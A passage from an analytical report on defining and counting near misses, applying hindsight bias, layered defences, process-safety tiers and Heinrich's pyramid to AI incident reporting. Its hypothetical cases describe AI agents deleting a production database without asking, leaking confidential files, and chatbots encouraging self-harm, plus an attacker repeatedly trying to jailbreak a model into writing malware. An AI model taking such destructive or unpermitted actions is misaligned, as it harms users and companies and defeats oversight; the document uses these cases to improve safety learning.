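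They apply the rules to the Hotel New World in Singapore, which collapsed at 11:25 one morning in March 1986, killing 33 people. The building had stood for 15 years with a fatal design error, so they treat the hour of its collapse as random. A collapse between seven in the evening and midnight, when the restaurant was open, could have killed hundreds. They estimate the chance of a collapse during busier hours that weekend at 25 per cent.

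The rules work less well when nobody knows the probabilities. In another case, Lin and colleagues start from a small earthquake in 1922 that occurred at an unknown place in the south of the Malay Peninsula and was felt in Singapore. They move it closer to the city in three steps, until the modelled shaking there reaches 10.5 per cent of the acceleration of gravity, more than twice the 4.5 per cent in the building code. They allow these moves because every location has an "equal, or equally unknown," likelihood. But not knowing how likely each location is doesn't make them all equally likely, and an analyst who treats them that way can put the earthquake wherever it does the most damage. They present the result as a reason for more research, and it doesn't support much more than that.

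A similar chain for the self-driving car might begin with a 0.2 probability that another vehicle is crossing. Suppose one crossing vehicle in 200 is a full school bus, and one collision in 1,000 with such a bus pushes it off a bridge. Each step sounds believable, but the probability of all three is one in a million. The judge should multiply the probabilities of the steps and stop extending the chain when the product reaches a minimum chosen beforehand.

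### How knowing the outcome distorts the judgement

Some of Woo's examples have a different weakness, which is that they rely on hindsight. One starts with an EgyptAir pilot who deliberately crashed a plane into the Atlantic in October 1999, and reaches an attack on a Manhattan skyscraper in a few changes. Woo reports that Osama bin Laden made the same connection at the time, so the path was imaginable. But Woo also says that there are many thousands of possible combinations of changes, and it is much easier to pick the right one after 2001.

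People tend to judge an outcome as more probable once they believe it happened, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked them to estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. He did not tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of the other four groups that a different outcome had occurred. Students who were told no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34 per cent, while those told it had happened gave it 57 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21 and 38 per cent. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the bias persisted.

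People classifying a near miss know that nobody was hurt. Hindsight bias makes that outcome look more likely than it was, so they tend to call harm implausible too often. If the same flaw later kills someone, the bias reverses, and earlier events that nobody thought worth recording start to look like obvious warnings. Some of the near misses that seem to precede a disaster may therefore be events that people reclassified afterwards.

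Knowing how a decision turned out biases people's judgement of it. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) opens with an experiment in which 20 students rated the quality of decisions in 15 cases, most of them medical. In one case, a surgeon performs a heart bypass that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but the operation kills 8 per cent of patients. The operation succeeded in some versions and the patient died in others, but the surgeon had the same information beforehand in every version. The students tended to rate a decision more highly when it turned out well, although most of the people Baron and Hershey asked thought that outcomes should not count.

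A careless AI release may look acceptable because nobody happened to be hurt, and the reviewer may see nothing to report. The same bias can make caution look mistaken. In 1976, the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated the area around a volcano, and critics called this unnecessary because no major eruption followed. Woo's 2017 paper cites a later probabilistic analysis which found that the danger had justified the evacuation.

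Asking reviewers to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough, given Fischhoff's second experiment. A better method is to give them an account that stops just before the outcome, ask for the probability of harm, and mix in cases that did end in harm so that they can't guess the outcome.

### What is harder for AI

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. Almost any output, including a disastrous one, was only a few random draws away, so how close a bad output came to appearing is nearly useless as a test of whether harm was plausible. A better test is how often the bad output would have appeared if the same request had been repeated many times.

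Investigators can often replay an AI event, which they can't do with an earthquake. This gives them much better evidence than most people who judge near misses have. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to tidy a folder, and the agent prepares a command that would delete a customer database but asks for permission first. Investigators restore the same starting conditions and run the task 1,000 times. If the agent deletes the database without asking in 30 runs, the probability of deletion was about 3 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point.

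If the agent never deletes the database in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a million such tasks a day would lead to about 3,000 deletions. The results also depend on how accurately the replays reconstruct the original event. The developer may have withdrawn the model, and the files, websites and earlier conversation that shaped its behaviour may have changed.

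Investigators can rerun a model to see how often it gives a harmful answer, but this doesn't show how users would respond. If a chatbot recommends mixing two cleaning products that give off a toxic gas, the probability of harm depends on whether the person does it. If anywhere between 1 and 50 per cent of users would follow the advice, the estimate of harm varies by a factor of 50, however precisely investigators know how often the chatbot gives it. Simulated experiments with volunteers could narrow the range. Often nobody knows what the actual user did. The asbestos objection then applies again, because someone may already have been hurt, in which case the event was an AI incident.

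The third difficulty is that harm may depend on a capability nobody has measured. Suppose a model answers one question about growing a dangerous pathogen, and the user then leaves. Serious harm may have been plausible if the model could have guided a novice through the remaining steps, but the answer may have added little to the danger if the model would have failed at the next step. Settling this takes a separate test of what the model can help people do, since more samples of the same answer can't show it. Until someone runs that test, "undetermined" is a more accurate label than "plausible" or "implausible".

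Ebert and colleagues hold that every judgement of risk is relative to a body of evidence, even when the speaker doesn't state that evidence. For AI events, the evidence is worth recording, with a date. If a test six months later shows that the model could have guided the novice after all, the classification should change, and the record should show that the first reviewer didn't have that result.

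## Does it matter whether a safeguard or luck prevented the harm?

When harm was plausible but did not occur, either a safeguard prevented it or the people at risk were lucky. Definitions of a near miss differ on whether both cases count.

Narrow definitions of a near miss include only events in which luck prevented the harm. The OECD's 2022 draft used a narrow definition, and psychologists who study near misses often do too. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) describes an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but did not, because "good fortune intervenes". Wide definitions also include events in which a safeguard prevented the harm. *Implementation of Incident Learning in the Safety and Quality Management of Radiotherapy*, an account of one hospital programme, counts events that did no harm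 "either by chance or through timely intervention".

### The case for each definition

The best argument for the narrow definition is that when a safeguard works, the system is behaving as designed. When a cash machine rejects a wrong PIN, nobody has nearly lost money. If an AI company's filter blocks thousands of requests a day and each one counts as a near miss, the total mostly measures how many people use the product. Counting this way also makes careful companies look bad. A developer that adds a second filter will record more near misses than a competitor that has no filters and never learns what its model produced.

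In *Fix and forget or fix and report*, a study of incident reporting in hospitals, a nurse describes picking up the wrong bag of intravenous fluid during a busy shift, noticing, and putting it back. The nurse had heard that this was a near miss and needed a report, but said staff "would drown in paperwork" if they filed one each time.

The argument for the wide definition is that every time a safeguard is needed, something earlier has failed. On the made-up hospital ward, one wrong order a month gets past the pharmacist, and half of those orders injure the patient. Under the narrow definition, the ward therefore averages one near miss every two months, the same as its rate of injuries. Near misses are supposed to give warning before an injury, but here the injury is as likely to come first. The wide definition also counts the 19 wrong orders that the pharmacist stops each month, so the warnings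 start almost at once.

Counting the catches also lets the hospital measure how well the safeguard works. If the pharmacist starts to miss 10 per cent of wrong orders instead of 5, perhaps because the pharmacy has lost staff, the hospital can see the change only if it counts both the orders the pharmacist stopped and those that got through. *Near Misses as Signals of System Vulnerability in Thoracic Surgery*, a review of patient safety research, similarly argues that problems staff intercept are early signs of strain and show where the margin of safety is shrinking.

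Supporters of the narrow definition are right that a lucky escape is more alarming than an error caught by a safeguard. A wrong order on the pharmacist's screen has a 2.5 per cent chance of injuring someone (0.05 × 0.5), while an overdose that has reached the patient has a 50 per cent chance. That is a good reason to label the two differently, but the hospital would learn much less if it discarded the 19 errors the pharmacist caught.

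Which definition suits an organisation may also depend on why it collects reports. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. Engineers looking for flaws have good reason to collect reports of errors that safeguards stopped. A regulator that issues penalties has less reason to collect them, because companies will soon stop reporting such errors if they expect to be fined for each one.

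### Layers of defence

The psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model is the usual way to picture how harm gets past defences. Each defence is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. Some holes come from active failures, which are slips, mistakes and rule violations by people working directly with the system. Others come from latent conditions, such as understaffing or a confusing screen, which designers and managers create and which may do no damage for years. The holes open, close and move, and an accident happens when holes in every slice line up.

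On the ward, the slices might be the hospital's tests of the software, the doctor's glance at the order, the pharmacist's check and the volume limit on the pump. The wide definition covers any dangerous order that gets through at least one slice and does no harm, while the narrow one covers only those that get through every slice and happen not to hurt the patient.

A stack of defences is weaker than it looks when one error can defeat them all. The picture can hide this, because readers may assume that the slices fail independently. Suppose four checks each miss one dangerous order in ten. If they fail independently, one dangerous order in 10,000 gets past all four. Now suppose that one dangerous order in 100 contains an error that defeats every check, such as a wrong concentration in a drug table that all of them rely on. About one in 100 then gets through, roughly a hundred times as many.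 The hospital can't discover this from separate failure counts for each check. It has to know which checks failed on the same order.

Some industries already classify events partly by the state of the defences. According to Perset and colleagues, the international scale for nuclear events covers damage to "defence-in-depth" as well as effects on people and on the barriers that contain radiation.

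### How process safety separates releases from demands

Refineries and chemical plants have a more detailed scheme. Their main danger is process material escaping from pipes and tanks, and companies rely on several barriers to prevent that. *Process safety*, from the oil and gas producers' association IOGP, recommends monitoring both the barriers that prevent an incident and those that keep it from escalating. The American Petroleum Institute sets out four tiers of indicators in its *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2016), also known as Recommended Practice 754.

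| Tier | API's name | What a company records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process safety event | The most serious releases of material |
| 2 | Process safety event | Less serious releases |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Events that stopped short of Tiers 1 and 2, such as a pressure rise that triggers an emergency shutdown |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management system performance | The upkeep of the defences, such as overdue inspections or training |

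The line between Tiers 2 and 3 depends mainly on whether a significant amount of material escaped. A large enough gas release is a Tier 1 event even if, by luck, the wind carries the gas over an empty field. An emergency shutdown that prevents the release goes in Tier 3. The scheme therefore ranks a release that was harmless by luck as more serious than one that a safeguard prevented, without requiring anyone to define a near miss.

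It also offers an answer to the complaint about the cash machine. A plant's ordinary controls adjust valves all day to keep the pressure steady, and nobody records each adjustment as a challenge to a safety system. An event counts as a challenge when the pressure rises beyond what those controls can handle and a separate safety device has to act. When an AI agent asks permission before deleting a file, as its designers intended, the request is like a routine valve adjustment. If the agent tries to delete the file without asking and a permission check blocks it, the event is closer to Tier 3.

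The CCPS, an American body for chemical process safety, calls its Tier 3 "Near Miss Performance Indicators", so it uses a broad definition of a near miss. But the industry does not treat all the tiers alike when it pools its data. An API reporting guide (2022) asks companies in its survey for Tier 1 and Tier 2 events. Demands on safety systems would be hard to compare between companies, because a plant with more shutdown systems will tend to record more shutdowns.

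### Good catches in medicine

Hospitals often call an intercepted error a "good catch", and some thank or reward staff who report one. They do this so that reporting feels like a credit to the person who noticed the error, because it can otherwise look like admitting a mistake.

Some hospital surveys separate mistakes that someone caught from mistakes that did no harm by luck. *Burnout and patient safety culture assessment in a secondary care hospital* asked staff, in separate questions, how often they reported three kinds of mistake: those caught and corrected before they affected the patient, those that could have harmed the patient but did not, and those with no potential for harm. The nurse's wrong bag of fluid fits the first kind, and an overdose that a patient happens to tolerate fits the second.

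Many catches go unrecorded. Another interviewee in *Fix and forget or fix and report* said that when a doctor writes an order in the wrong patient's chart, nurses just phone the doctor and have it moved. If they had a chance to fix it, the interviewee said, "it's not considered a near miss". These staff apply something like the narrow definition, whatever the official policy is. The nurses in *Understanding nurses' experiences with near-miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* also regarded such errors as part of the daily routine, and one complained that there were no clear criteria for telling a big mistake from a small one.

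Fixing the chart protects one patient. But if ten nurses each fix one misplaced order in a week and none reports it, nobody learns that the charting software makes it easy to confuse two patients.

How close an error came to causing harm also seems to affect whether people report it. In *Resilience vs. vulnerability*, Jung and colleagues (2021) studied near misses at different distances from harm in radiation oncology and found that staff do not treat or report them all equally. They point out that people can take the same event as evidence that "we avoided failure" or that "we nearly failed". The label "good catch" encourages the first interpretation. It may bring in more reports but also make each one seem less urgent, although none of these studies tested that.

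### Why lucky escapes look like successes

People often treat a near miss as a success even when luck, not a safeguard, prevented the harm. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which chance helped to avert failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from those for the manager who failed. Baron and Hershey found the same outcome bias in ratings of surgeons, but here the near miss included a visible warning, which made little difference to the ratings.

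A second set of studies looked at what people do after a near miss. Participants ran the daily operations of a Mars rover and could consult estimates of possible wheel damage. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who knew about near misses tended to choose the riskier option because the situation felt less dangerous to them.

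It could be argued that these people were being sensible, since surviving a danger is some evidence that the danger is small. But it usually isn't much evidence. Suppose a manager thinks a flaw destroys either 10 or 40 per cent of missions and considers the two figures equally likely, which makes the overall risk 25 per cent. After one mission survives, the probability that the lower figure is correct rises to

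0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6,

and the overall risk falls to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 22 per cent. One escape justifies a drop of three percentage points. If the near miss also revealed a flaw that nobody knew about, the estimate should probably go up. Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating as an explanation and concluded that people were not necessarily lowering the probability of failure at all. They felt safer at the same odds.

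How people respond to a near miss depends heavily on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined this in three settings: evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and handling risk in deep-water oil drilling. Participants varied in how much they knew about the hazards. When people saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur, they underestimated the next danger and took more risks. When they saw it as a disaster that almost happened, the effect reversed and they took more precautions.

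A later study, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), suggests that how people interpret a near miss depends on whether it had obvious bad effects. Participants told about an earlier hurricane that had missed and done no damage were less likely to protect themselves from the next one than those told nothing or those told about a near miss with conspicuous bad effects. The harmless near miss made them more optimistic but did not change their general appetite for risk. Dillon's *Close encounters*, an article for people who work on disasters, attributes this to a change in how bad people expect the next event to be, more than in how likely they think it is.

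These choices were mostly hypothetical, and people may behave less consistently in real storms. Dillon also describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina, many of whom had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions. Evacuating for a false alarm is a different experience from staying at home and escaping harm, so the study does not directly contradict the experiments.

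Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin define near misses as events in which luck prevented the harm, so their experiments don't show how people react when a safeguard works. But the experiments do undermine one assumption behind the narrow definition, that lucky escapes are alarming enough to get attention by themselves. People seem quite capable of treating a lucky escape as a success, so an organisation has to record that it was lucky and what nearly happened.

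### Cases that are partly both

Many events are hard to attribute to either a safeguard or luck, sometimes because a measure meant for another purpose happens to prevent the harm. Suppose an AI agent starts sending a company's confidential files to the wrong client, and a monthly spending cap shuts it down halfway through the first file. The company set the cap deliberately, but to save money. The company was lucky, because next month the agent might make the same mistake with plenty of budget left. An expired password that keeps an agent out of a system is the same sort of luck.

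Sometimes a user happens to notice the error, as when a lawyer spots that a chatbot has invented a court case just before submitting a filing that cites it. The chatbot's developer may regard the lawyer as a safeguard, because the terms of use tell people to check the output. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often users in that position check. The check largely works as a safeguard if nine in ten lawyers would have caught the error, but the developer was lucky if only one in ten would have, whatever the terms of use require.

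The narrow definition does worst when several safeguards fail and the last one holds. A planned measure stopped the harm, so the event is not a near miss, even though one more failure might have led to a disaster. The self-driving car at the empty junction is a near miss, because only the lack of traffic prevented a crash. Most safety engineers would surely rather hear about the event in which every safeguard but one failed.

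Events in which an attacker gives up are even harder to classify. Suppose someone tries 40 ways of getting a model to write malware, is refused each time and leaves. If the refusals wore the attacker down, the safeguard worked. But the attacker may have switched to another model or stopped for an unrelated reason, when a 41st attempt would have succeeded. The developer can see from its logs that the attempts stopped, but rarely why.

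### Recording three facts

These cases suggest that an organisation should stop relying on a yes-or-no label to show why no harm occurred. "Near miss" can keep its wide meaning, and each record can state three facts: which safeguards the event tested, which of them failed, and what finally stopped the harm. "Unknown" should be an acceptable entry for any of the three, and will often be needed in cases like that of the attacker who left.

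A made-up case shows the difference. A software company asks an AI coding agent to delete some old test data. A settings file wrongly labels the production database, the live one that holds customers' orders, as a test copy. The agent prepares a command to delete it. The company has five safeguards:

1. The agent's instructions forbid it to touch production data.
2. The agent's login is supposed to work only on test systems.
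3. A second AI model reviews each command for danger.
4. An engineer must approve every deletion.
5. A lock on the production database blocks deletion until an administrator removes it.

The danger is realistic. Wei and Heim's list of recent harms includes a case in which a general-purpose AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. The table shows four ways the invented company might escape harm.

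| What happens | Safeguards called on | Safeguards that failed | What stopped the harm | Near miss if only luck counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The login has no access to production | 1, 2 | 1 | The login limit | No |
| The command gets as far as the lock, which blocks it | 1 to 5 | 1 to 4 | The lock | No |
| Nobody had switched the lock on, but the database is restarting and cannot accept the command | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | A restart at the right moment | Yes |
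| A colleague who is idly watching the agent's activity halts it after the engineer's approval | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | A colleague with no duty to watch | Probably |

All four cases are near misses in the wide sense, but that label alone hides how much more serious it was for the command to reach the lock than to be stopped at the login. The narrow definition separates the lock case from the restart case, although both call for nearly the same repairs. In both cases, the login worked where it should not have, and the reviewing model and the engineer approved the command. If they approved it because they trusted the label in the settings file, one error defeated two checks that the company had counted as independent. The company might then have the reviewing model look up what a database contains before approving its deletion.

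The record covers only the safeguards that the event tested. When the colleague halts the agent, nobody finds out whether the lock was on. Someone should check that, and also whether there was a recent backup, since the backup determines whether a deletion would have taken an afternoon to fix or put the company out of business.

Writing a full account of every blocked command would recreate the nurse's paperwork problem. If the login limit blocks agents hundreds of times a week, it is enough to count the blocks automatically and look more closely when the number jumps. A full account is worth writing when several safeguards fail together, when only one is left, or when something unplanned stops the harm.

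The wording of the record also matters, because the same event can be described as a disaster that did not occur ("The deletion lock worked") or as one that almost happened ("The login, the reviewing model and the engineer all let the command through"). If Tinsley and colleagues' results carry over from hurricanes and oil rigs to software, engineers who read the second version are more likely to fix the login.

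## Do frequent minor events predict rare disasters?

A record of near misses helps people fix the faults behind them. Many safety managers also hope to use it to forecast accidents, on the theory that minor and serious events occur in a steady proportion. The theory dates from 1931, and the evidence for it is much weaker than its fame suggests. If it were true of AI, a developer could count harmless errors and estimate how soon a serious one would follow.

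### Heinrich's and Bird's pyramids

Herbert Heinrich, who worked in the American insurance industry, estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that out of 330 workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. People usually draw these figures as a triangle or pyramid. In 1969 Frank Bird, of the Insurance Company of North America, produced a version with four levels: one serious or disabling injury, 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damage property, and 600 incidents with no visible harm. Bird analysed 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies, but took the figure of 600 from interviews in which workers described close calls.

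Nobody can check Heinrich's data. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, describes an unsuccessful search for the original research. Even Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a fifth edition of the book, had only the earlier editions to work from. Those editions differ on what Heinrich counted. In the first, the 330 accidents "all have the same cause". In the second they are similar, and in the third they also involve the same person. Only the fourth edition, 28 years after the first, gives the size of the study, over 5,000 cases. Manuele points out that the ratio would then require files on more than 4,500 accidents that injured nobody, and companies rarely kept such files. The later wording also implies, absurdly, that a builder who fell from the tenth floor would have a 10 in 11 chance of escaping unhurt.

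The top level of Heinrich's pyramid also includes much less severe injuries than most people assume. A "major injury" was any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, and most were not even fractures. Manuele mentions a safety director who thought that one death and 30 injuries with time off work had confirmed the ratio, but all 31 were major injuries by Heinrich's definition. Heinrich's figures therefore do not show how often minor events precede deaths, let alone disasters.

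People who cite the pyramid often conflate three claims: that minor and major events occur in a fixed ratio, that they have the same causes, and that preventing minor events prevents a matching share of major ones. These claims need separate tests. If every driver started wearing a seat belt, crashes would have the same causes as before, but fewer would be fatal, so the ratio of minor to fatal crashes would change.

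### The ratio

Researchers have found very different ratios of minor to serious events. One estimate from West German accident records was 70,000 near accidents for every death. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, argues that each kind of work will have its own ratio. Railway maintenance workers, for instance, tend to have either a near miss or a fatal accident, with few events of intermediate severity.

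Hospital reports have roughly the expected shape. Wei and Heim cite figures in which under 1 per cent of reported events caused major harm and 82 per cent caused no harm. But these are proportions of the events that staff chose to report. Suppose a hospital records 1,000 events in a year, 8 of which caused major harm. The next year it makes reporting easier, and staff record 2,000 more harmless events. The share with major harm drops from 0.8 per cent to under 0.3 per cent, although there were still 8 such events. The hospital also could not use the original share to predict that the next 1,000 reports will include 8 cases of major harm.

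A ratio is more meaningful when it covers only one type of accident, but it may still be very imprecise because disasters are rare. Between 1994 and 2007, US airports recorded 199 category A runway incursions, in which a collision was narrowly avoided, and three fatal runway incursions. That is about one fatal event for every 66 narrow escapes. With only three fatal events, however, the true figure could be anywhere from one for every 23 to one for every 320, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

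### Shared causes

Heinrich's evidence for shared causes came from a separate analysis of about 50,000 accident reports, which assigned a single cause to each accident. The chart of the results appeared only in the first edition. The fifth edition, from 1980, rejects the idea of shared causes. It reports that handling materials accounted for 25 per cent of temporary total disabilities but only 6 per cent of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity accounted for 13 per cent of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of the lesser injuries.

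Wright objects that such figures don't separate the causes of an accident from the causes of its severity. A level-crossing collision may happen because a driver tries to beat the train or because the warning lights fail. The number of deaths depends on other things, such as the train's speed and how many passengers it carries. A near miss at the crossing could therefore have the same causes as a disaster there. This is a fair point about crossings, but it doesn't make the pyramid valid as a general rule, because a strained back and an electrocution usually have different causes as well as different outcomes.

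To test the idea, Wright coded the causes of 240 incidents at one British railway company, in work also published with Tjerk van der Schaaf. The incidents fell into three groups: those with deaths or injuries, those with damage, and near misses. Wright assigned 750 causes in all, from a list of 21 types such as fatigue, maintenance and poor communication. For 18 of the types, the share of causes did not differ significantly between the groups. The exceptions were training, procedures and errors due to a lack of knowledge. Training problems made up 7.7 per cent of causes in the injury group but 0.7 per cent in the near-miss group.

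Those differences may come from the investigations, since formal inquiries examined many of the serious accidents in depth, while many near misses were reported voluntarily by drivers, who may be unaware of gaps in their own knowledge. But the sample had far fewer serious accidents than near misses, so the test could easily have missed real differences in the other 18 causes. Wright calls the result "qualified support" for shared causes, which seems about right. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007) studied only trains that had passed a stop signal on Dutch railways, and found matching patterns of causes in accidents and near misses (*Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*).

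Minor events are poor predictors of major ones when the two are of different kinds. Wright describes a 1993 comparison of chemical plants in which Tinline and Wright found little or no correlation between escapes of material and injuries that kept workers off work. At a Dutch chemical plant, the safety researcher Andrew Hale found that almost all such injuries happened during activities like walking around the site or using the stairs. He concluded that only near misses with the potential to become serious are likely to share causes with serious accidents.

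The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 is the best-known example. It killed 15 people and injured about 180. The site's managers had been reassured by its good record on ordinary workplace injuries. Workers restarting a processing unit had overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and ignited. The US Chemical Safety Board found that most of the tower's 17 start-ups in the previous five years had involved abnormally high pressures and liquid levels. BP had not investigated those start-ups as near misses. The same vent system had also released flammable vapour eight times between 1994 and 2004.

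The frequent small events that gave warning of the Texas City explosion were bad start-ups and vapour releases, whereas the injury rate counted slips and cuts. After the disaster, the US Chemical Safety Board recommended new indicators, and the American Petroleum Institute wrote its tiered indicators for releases and safety systems in response.

### Whether fewer minor events mean fewer deaths

Long-term figures suggest that minor and major injuries can fall together, though not at the same rate. According to the 1980 edition of Heinrich's book, the frequency of accidents in American industry fell by 80 per cent over about 40 years, and the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by 67 per cent. The book treats this as only a partial success, while Wright sees it as a sign that frequency and severity are related. Manuele cites US insurance data for 1999 to 2003 in which claims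 over $50,000 fell by only about a fifth as much as claims under $2,000. None of these figures shows that one decline caused the other, because machinery, medicine and the mix of jobs may also have changed.

Airlines provide some of the evidence against the pyramid. Barnett and Wang (2000), in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, measure safety by a passenger's risk of dying on a randomly chosen flight. Someone who took one US domestic jet flight every day would, on average, go about 19,000 years before dying in a crash. Among major US airlines from January 1990 to March 1996, death risk had a slight negative correlation with incidents (−0.10), accidents (−0.29) and serious accidents (−0.34). If minor events predicted deaths, these correlations should be positive.

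There were only about ten major airlines, and fatal crashes were rare, so correlations this small could be due to chance. They give passengers no reason to choose an airline by its incident count, but they don't show that incidents make an airline safer either. Trends over time can also mislead. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents and incidents per 100,000 US domestic flights doubled, while the passenger death risk per flight fell by two-thirds.

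The strongest evidence for the pyramid comes from mining. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. They tested whether a mine's injuries and near misses in one year predicted a death there in the next. The table gives the odds ratio for each additional event. Because deaths are rare, an odds ratio of 1.08 means the chance of a fatal year is about 8 per cent higher.

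| Event in the previous year | Odds ratio, each type alone | Odds ratio, allowing for hours worked and the other types |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury that needed treatment but cost no working days | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Yorio and Moore found that near misses predicted deaths even after adjusting for mine size, but the adjustment removed most of the apparent effect. Larger mines have more near misses and more deaths because they have more hours of work in which something can go wrong, so a comparison of raw counts would largely measure this exposure.

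The mines' near misses were also serious. The law requires mines to report events such as explosions, roof falls and hoist failures even when nobody is hurt. About three-quarters of the near misses were unplanned falls of rock from the roof or working face, which can easily kill anyone underneath. The result supports counting events that could easily have killed someone, but it doesn't show that all small mishaps matter.

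No fixed ratio emerged. Yorio and Moore equate one disabling injury with about 83 near misses, but odds ratios multiply, so the first column of the table implies about 25 (1.08²⁵ ≈ 6.8) and the second about 16. Injuries that caused no lost working days also predicted deaths better than those that did, the reverse of the expected order. The expected order appeared when Yorio and Moore regrouped the data by the number of days lost. After adjusting for hours worked, mines with more than 100 lost or restricted days had 2.69 times the odds of a death the next year compared with mines that had none. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a later analysis of the same government databases, also supports applying the pyramid to individual mines, with caveats.

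Yorio and Moore expect that reducing minor events would reduce deaths by an unknown proportion. This is plausible, but their study compared mines and did not test the effect of trying to reduce minor events at a mine. Good management may explain why a mine has both few near misses and few deaths. A manager could also lower the count of minor events by discouraging reports, which would not make anyone safer.

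### What AI incident counts measure

According to Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, reports in the AI Incident Database grew by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and the total for 2025 had passed that for 2024 by October. AI incident counts have problems that are less serious in mining, so this rise may not represent the base of a growing pyramid.

A single flaw in an AI system can produce thousands of almost identical events. If a thousand hospitals install the dosing assistant, the same conversion error could produce 10,000 tenfold overdose orders before anyone corrects it, whereas a roof fall in one mine doesn't cause roof falls in a thousand others. Heinrich's ratio would predict about 30 major injuries from those orders. On the made-up figures for the ward, where 2.5 per cent of wrong orders injure a patient, there would be 250 injuries. If the flaw instead made the assistant misspell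 doctors' names 10,000 times, there would probably be no injuries. One software update could also stop either error in every hospital at once, without making any other part of the system safer.

It isn't clear what counts as one event. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12, which together described between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Almost all of the increase in instances came from two broad entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about chatbot personas on several platforms. In the OECD's monitor, matching entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After Mengesha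 and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Public databases also depend on what journalists cover. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A declining share doesn't mean the harm is becoming less common. If deepfakes dominate the news for six months, privacy failures may make up a smaller share of reports even if more of them occur.

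Comparing incidents with the total amount of AI news removes some of the effect of growing media interest. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although they seem to be getting more attention. In a presentation about the monitor, the OECD (2026) describes the rate as stable relative to all the AI-related events the monitor detects. Both comparisons make the rapid rise in the raw count look much less dramatic. But the amount of news is a poor substitute for exposure. For example, more articles about AI companies' finances would lower the share of incidents even if AI products were no safer.

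### Separating harm from exposure

The number of near-miss reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × near misses per use × share of near misses reported.

Suppose a company receives 200 near-miss reports in a year when customers use its AI agent 10 million times. The next year it receives 600 reports from 50 million uses. Reports have tripled, but use has grown fivefold, so the rate has fallen from 20 to 12 per million uses. If customers reported the same share of near misses in both years, each use became less likely to cause one.

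If that assumption is wrong, the rate may have risen. For example, if customers reported 10 per cent of near misses in the first year and 5 per cent in the second, the true number rose from 2,000 to 12,000, and the rate rose by 20 per cent, from 200 to 240 per million uses. Even if the rate did fall by 40 per cent, there were still three times as many near misses. If each was as likely as before to end in harm, the company should expect three times as many injuries or losses.

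Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for estimating trends in harm and exposure from public data. An analyst first specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. If exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, the trend is "mitigating", and if both rise, it is "escalating". When the evidence is too weak to tell, the analyst should label the trend "unclassifiable".

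Their main example concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimate about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the rate fell from 60 to 33 per cent of conversations. These are counts of bad responses, not of injuries, so many of the conversations would be near misses in the terms used here, or events whose outcome is unknown.

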